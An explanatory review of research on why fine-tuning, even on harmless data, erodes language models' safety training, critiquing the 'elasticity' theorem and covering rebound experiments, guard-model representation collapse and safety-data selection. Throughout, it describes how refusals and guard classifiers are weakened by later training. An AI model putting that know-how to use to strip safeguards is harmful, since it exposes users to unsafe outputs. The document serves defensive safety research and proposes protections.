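Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can undo some of its safety training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Two Qwen models lost some of theirs after training on reasoning problems. The loss might happen because safety datasets are so much smaller than the pretraining data, or because of what the safety datasets contain. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that size is the cause. It calls a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

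### A model as a compressor of several datasets

A language model can compress text, because a token it assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units, so training a model on a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset.

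Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a single code for three datasets at once: the pretraining data, a much smaller safety set, and an even smaller set from later fine-tuning. Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety set, and let $l$ be the size of the later set divided by the size of the safety set. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates for the pretraining data and the safety set, their theorem states that for large $k$ and small $l$

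$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor that does not depend on $k$. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches further.

If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and safety-tuned on 100 million, $k$ is 10,000. If the constant is 1, later fine-tuning that changes the compression of the pretraining data by 0.00001 bits per token changes the compression of the safety data by 0.1 bits per token. For Olmo 3's safety prompts, $k$ would be around 50,000.

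### Checking the theorem

The factor of $k$ is correct, but the theorem does not predict that safety training will be lost. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be the frequencies of a given response in the three datasets, scaled so that each averages 1 over all possible responses. A model that fits the pooled data perfectly gives this response the weight $(kX_1+X_2+lX_3)/(k+1+l)$, and $\gamma_j$ is the average of $X_j$ times the logarithm of that weight. The proof assumes that the three frequencies are independent. Differentiating at $l=0$ then gives

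$$\frac{d\gamma_j}{dl} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{X_j}{kX_1+X_2}\right]-\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Now multiply the equation for the pretraining data by $k$ and add the one for the safety data. The expectations add up to 1 and so do the subtracted terms, which leaves

$$k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}+\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=0.$$

So $\gamma_2$ changes exactly $k$ times as fast as $\gamma_1$ but in the opposite direction, which contradicts the theorem's claim that both rise. The published proof gets a positive sign for the pretraining data by dropping $X_2$ from a denominator, even though the effect of $X_2$ there is as large as the final result.

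Ji and colleagues also misinterpret the sign of $\gamma$. They define it as a constant minus the code length, so a higher value means better compression, but they read a rise as a deterioration. By their definition, adding a little unrelated data makes the model compress the safety data slightly better and the pretraining data slightly worse. This can happen because unrelated data spread the model's probability more evenly, which improves compression of a small dataset that the pretraining data predict badly.

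The changes are also tiny. Ji and colleagues assume that the frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare, and they name this as the main limitation of their theory. The factor of $k$ doesn't depend on this assumption, as the derivation above shows, but the size of the effect does. If the distribution's exponent is 3, $k$ is 10,000 and the later dataset is a tenth the size of the safety set, the compression of the safety data changes by about two millionths of a bit per response, which is too small to explain a visible loss of refusals.

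A more basic problem is that the theorem describes one model fitted to all the data together, whereas real fine-tuning is sequential. Unless developers mix old examples into the later dataset, the training loss does not penalize forgetting what the model learned before. How much it forgets then depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the content of the new data, none of which appear in the theorem. Dataset size may still matter in sequential training, as it seemed to when BERT kept the effect of a large fine-tuning set after training on a small one, but that is an empirical finding separate from the theorem.

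Finally, compression depends only on output probabilities, so elasticity makes no prediction about which layers return to their pretrained state.

### Resistance and rebound in experiments

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. The first set tests what Ji and colleagues call resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. They divided a fine-tuning set into three equal parts and saved the model after training on each part, as checkpoints 1, 2 and 3. Then they collected each checkpoint's responses to new prompts. They trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones (back). The table gives the training loss between checkpoints 1 and 3.

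| Loss, back and forward | Alpaca (instructions) | TruthfulQA (factual questions) | BeaverTails (safe answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.1666, 0.2346 | 0.2011, 0.2542 | 0.2845, 0.2883 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.1835, 0.2345 | 0.1825, 0.2429 | 0.2464, 0.2606 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2341, 0.2589 | 0.2393, 0.2898 | 0.2277, 0.2709 |

Training a later checkpoint on an earlier checkpoint's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring checkpoints, though the narrowest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions used different target texts. If checkpoint 1's responses are more predictable than checkpoint 3's, almost any model would reach a lower loss on them. Training an unrelated model on both sets of responses would have provided a baseline. Checkpoint 1 had also gone through a third of the fine-tuning, so returning to it is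 not the same as returning to the pretrained model.

To test for rebound, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models that had trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. Most of the fall came early, after which the curves levelled off. (Ji and colleagues present these results as graphs, without a table of scores.)

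The steeper drop is weak evidence by itself, because a model that starts with a higher score has further to fall. The lower final score is stronger evidence. However, the second stage trained the models directly on the opposite behaviour, which would lower any model's score whether or not models tend to revert towards their pretrained state.

Rebound seemed to grow with model size. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more of their positive behaviour early on and less afterwards. The theorem's factor $k$ does not include model size, so this finding does not test the theorem. TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens showed a similar trend with more pretraining, as did checkpoints from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens on the film reviews. Checkpoints trained on more tokens had also received more updates, so the experiment does not show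 which of the two was responsible.

In further tests on film reviews, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded, as did models whose second stage used DPO instead of supervised training. When the researchers trained on negative reviews first, the models moved back towards positive ones just as easily. So the cause of the rebound isn't specific to safety.

### A reply that follows training step by step

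Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid the assumption of joint fitting. They calculate how a single update changes the probability $s$ of a safe response, which makes their theory applicable to training in stages. It assumes that the degree to which one example's update affects another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. In the simplest case, with one-token responses that do not affect one another, the change is proportional to

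$$s(1-s)\left[(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2 - s\sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_i p_i(a_i-b_i)\right].$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of response $i$ among the model's safe responses, $b_i$ is its share among the unsafe ones, and $p_i$ is its frequency in the new training data. The first two terms make up what Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, and the last sum is the effect of the new data. The rebound force arises because each supervised update pushes down every response in proportion to its current probability but pushes up only the responses in the new data.

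Suppose a model gives a safe response with probability 0.9 and has ten unsafe responses, each with probability 0.01. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound terms add up to 0.01 − 0.90, or −0.89. If it has ten equally common ways of refusing, they add up to 0.01 − 0.09, or −0.08, so the downward push on the varied refusals is about a tenth as strong. On this account, refusals are easier to lose when they are uniform.

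Because of the factor $s(1-s)$, the formula does not always predict a faster rebound after deeper safety training. With a single refusal wording, it gives a change proportional to −0.080 at $s=0.9$ but only −0.010 at $s=0.99$, so the model that refuses more reliably loses its refusals more slowly at first.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on the pretrained models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which they first trained briefly on Alpaca to follow instructions. They then gave the models safety training of different lengths, followed by training on unsafe answers. The models quickly returned to their original safety level, however long the safety training had lasted. This matches the rebound in the earlier experiments, but not the finding that more safety training makes it faster. Misaligned models were equally unstable, and a few steps of training on harmless responses removed most of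 the bad behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had introduced.

Huang and colleagues then built four safety datasets with increasing variety, from a single fixed refusal template to responses rewritten in styles such as playful, technical and poetic. Models trained on the less varied sets reached a lower safety level and lost it faster, even when compared from the same starting level. This also happened when the later data were harmless Alpaca instructions, the result most relevant to accidental loss of safety. They intended Alpaca as a neutral dataset that would isolate the rebound force. But the models had first learned to follow instructions from Alpaca, so training on it again may have actively restored their earlier tendency to comply.

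Later fine-tuning can return a model's safety behaviour to its baseline level without erasing every trace of the safety training. In Gemma-2-2B, Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints whose safety scores had fallen back to the baseline and measured the log-probability they gave to the original safety data. In one run, it was −1.376 per token for the base model, −1.152 for a model that had received 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 for one that had received 1,024. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 25%, 32% and 35%. The base model had not gone through the later training, so the first difference may partly reflect that training. The rise from 32% to 35% is better evidence of a lasting trace because both models had gone through it, and the two other runs showed the same pattern. Models that had received more safety training also relearned it faster, so a little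 more safety training may repair them efficiently.

Some later fine-tuning examples can also do more harm to safety training than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single training examples and reports that the reversion comes mainly from those with large gradients, where the desired response is far from what the safety-trained model would predict. It proposes choosing training examples by their gradients to protect safety. This fits the explanation in *RL's Razor*, where training on responses close to the model's own caused less disturbance.

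### Safety classifiers after harmless training

The evidence so far in this section concerns only outputs. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues also examined hidden states in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper. They studied guard models, which developers place in front of another model to detect harmful requests. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples, using low-rank adapters and about 190 updates. The table gives results at the final layer. The Fisher score is the distance between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless inputs, divided by the spread within the two groups.

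| Before and after fine-tuning | Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | LlamaGuard-3-8B | WildGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful prompts | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Neither refused nor complied | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |
| CKA with the original | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |
| Average cosine with the original | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.12 | 1.00 → 0.30 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |

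Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data destroyed Granite Guardian's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They suggest that guard models concentrate this distinction in a few directions, which makes it efficient but fragile.

The refusal rates are poor evidence for this. They come from a keyword search for refusals or harmful content in the responses to only 20 prompts. A guard model classifies requests, so the search may not count a correct answer of "unsafe" as a refusal. The original LlamaGuard-3 "refused" only one of the 20 prompts, and 18 of its outputs fitted neither category, which suggests that the test suits guard models poorly. After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian complied with none of the prompts. It may have stopped answering in the expected format while keeping some ability to detect harm. Comparing the probabilities it gives to its harmful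 and harmless labels would test this directly.

A broken output format wouldn't explain the hidden states, however, because the researchers measured them on the same prompts before the model wrote anything. A CKA of exactly zero is still suspicious. With only 64 texts, as here, uncorrected CKA would give even unrelated random 1,000-dimensional vectors a score of about 0.94. A model that had merely rearranged its representations would therefore be unlikely to score 0.00, but many implementations would return that score if the hidden states no longer varied from text to text.

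The other zeros would also appear if every final hidden state had become a vector of zeros, perhaps through a numerical error. The cosine, the Fisher score and the distance between the two groups would then all come out as 0.00 in code that guards against division by zero. The drift ratio could have the same cause. Hossain and colleagues report that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's hidden states lay in a subspace they had chosen to capture safety. But if the new state is zero, the change is the original state with its sign reversed, and the 77% describes where the original state lay. This explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't quite fit a two-dimensional plot in the paper, which shows the groups 0.04 apart after fine-tuning rather than exactly zero. Repeating the run with another seed and checking the raw hidden states would settle the question.

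The other two guard models give more believable evidence of partial change. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly even though its refusals fell from seven prompts to one, so its hidden states still separated the two groups. On four larger sets of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge, the share of successful attacks on WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Hossain and colleagues argue that measures of structure, such as CKA and the Fisher score, predict safety better than how far the hidden states moved. Three models are too few to establish this, and their own figures for LlamaGuard-3 contradict it, since its refusals rose while both measures fell.

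In a layer-by-layer comparison of a LlamaGuard model, movement within the safety subspace rose from 28.8 at layer 20 to 54.4 at layer 31. The researchers say this confirms that safety representations are mostly in the late layers. But movement usually increases in later layers during ordinary fine-tuning too, and they didn't measure it in comparable subspaces unrelated to safety.

The proposed protection adds a term to the training loss that penalizes changes, within the safety subspace, to the hidden states of a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The penalty gives more weight to directions in which those states have large values, and it grows when its gradient conflicts with the task's gradient. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning and its CKA was 0.98, while the share of successful attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, below its original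 level. However, the results don't include a measure of how well the models learned the Alpaca task, so they can't rule out that the penalty preserved safety by preventing most learning.

### Safety data that resemble the later task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested the effect of the safety data's content by holding the amount of safety data fixed. They started with pretrained Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models, trained each on 52,000 general instructions mixed with safety examples, then fine-tuned it on a harmless task, either Alpaca instructions or SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

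Hsiung and colleagues selected safety examples from a pool of 7,774 harmful requests with safe responses. They used a chat model with no safety training to measure how similar each example was to the later fine-tuning task. For each safety example, they took the model's last-layer hidden state at the final token and computed its average cosine similarity with the hidden states of the task examples. Then they trained models on the most similar safety examples, the least similar ones, or a random selection. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully after the later fine-tuning.

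| Model and later task | No safety data | 1,000 random | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 55.3% | 56.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 55.7% | 48.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 49.7% | 59.3% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 85.0% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

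The least similar examples gave better protection than the most similar ones in all 16 comparisons across four models, two harmless tasks and two amounts of safety data. Hsiung and colleagues highlight a gap of up to 10.33 percentage points (80.33% versus 70.00% in the last row). The gap was larger for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum with 1,000 safety examples, at 20 points.

Part of the 10.33-point gap may have existed before the later fine-tuning. On average over the later tasks, the 13B models trained on the most similar examples already answered 16.67% of harmful requests, compared with 10.33% for those trained on the least similar ones. Many of the other gaps are only three to five points, and the study does not report repeated runs with different seeds, so the consistent direction of the gaps is more convincing than any single gap.

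So the kind of safety data matters even when the amount is the same, but the amount mattered more in the Llama models. Going from 5,000 random examples to all 7,774 lowered the harmful share by 7 to 23 points, while switching from the most to the least similar 5,000 lowered it by 3 to 10. In the Gemma models, the two effects were closer in size. The larger set also raised the safety share of the training mix from about 9% to 13%, so the size comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding more distinct examples.

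Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when safety examples resemble the later task's data, both use the same internal pathways, so training on the later task overwrites the weights that produce refusals. This is a hypothesis, because they did not measure hidden states or weights after the later fine-tuning. The least similar examples also had more widely spread similarity scores, so they may have been more varied. Variety could explain part of their benefit, as it did in the experiments with different refusal styles. Testing a varied set of safety examples that all resemble the later task would help separate the two explanations.

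A company that offers fine-tuning could use the similarity score to choose a starting model whose safety data differ from a customer's data. Calculating the score takes 5 to 10 minutes on one GPU but requires access to the safety data. Adding safety examples to the customer's data protected the models more than choosing a different starting model did. For Llama-2-7B trained on all 7,774 original safety examples, making safety examples 3% of the later data reduced the share of harmful responses from 29.7% to 2.7% with SAMSum and from 32.3% to 21.7% with Alpaca. The quality of its SAMSum summaries stayed about the same.

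Another method pairs the added safety examples with a secret phrase, which the company then puts in front of every user request. When these examples made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, the share of harmful responses was 2.0% after fine-tuning on SAMSum and 3.7% after Alpaca. This protection depends on the company controlling the model's input, so it would not help with a model that customers run on their own computers.
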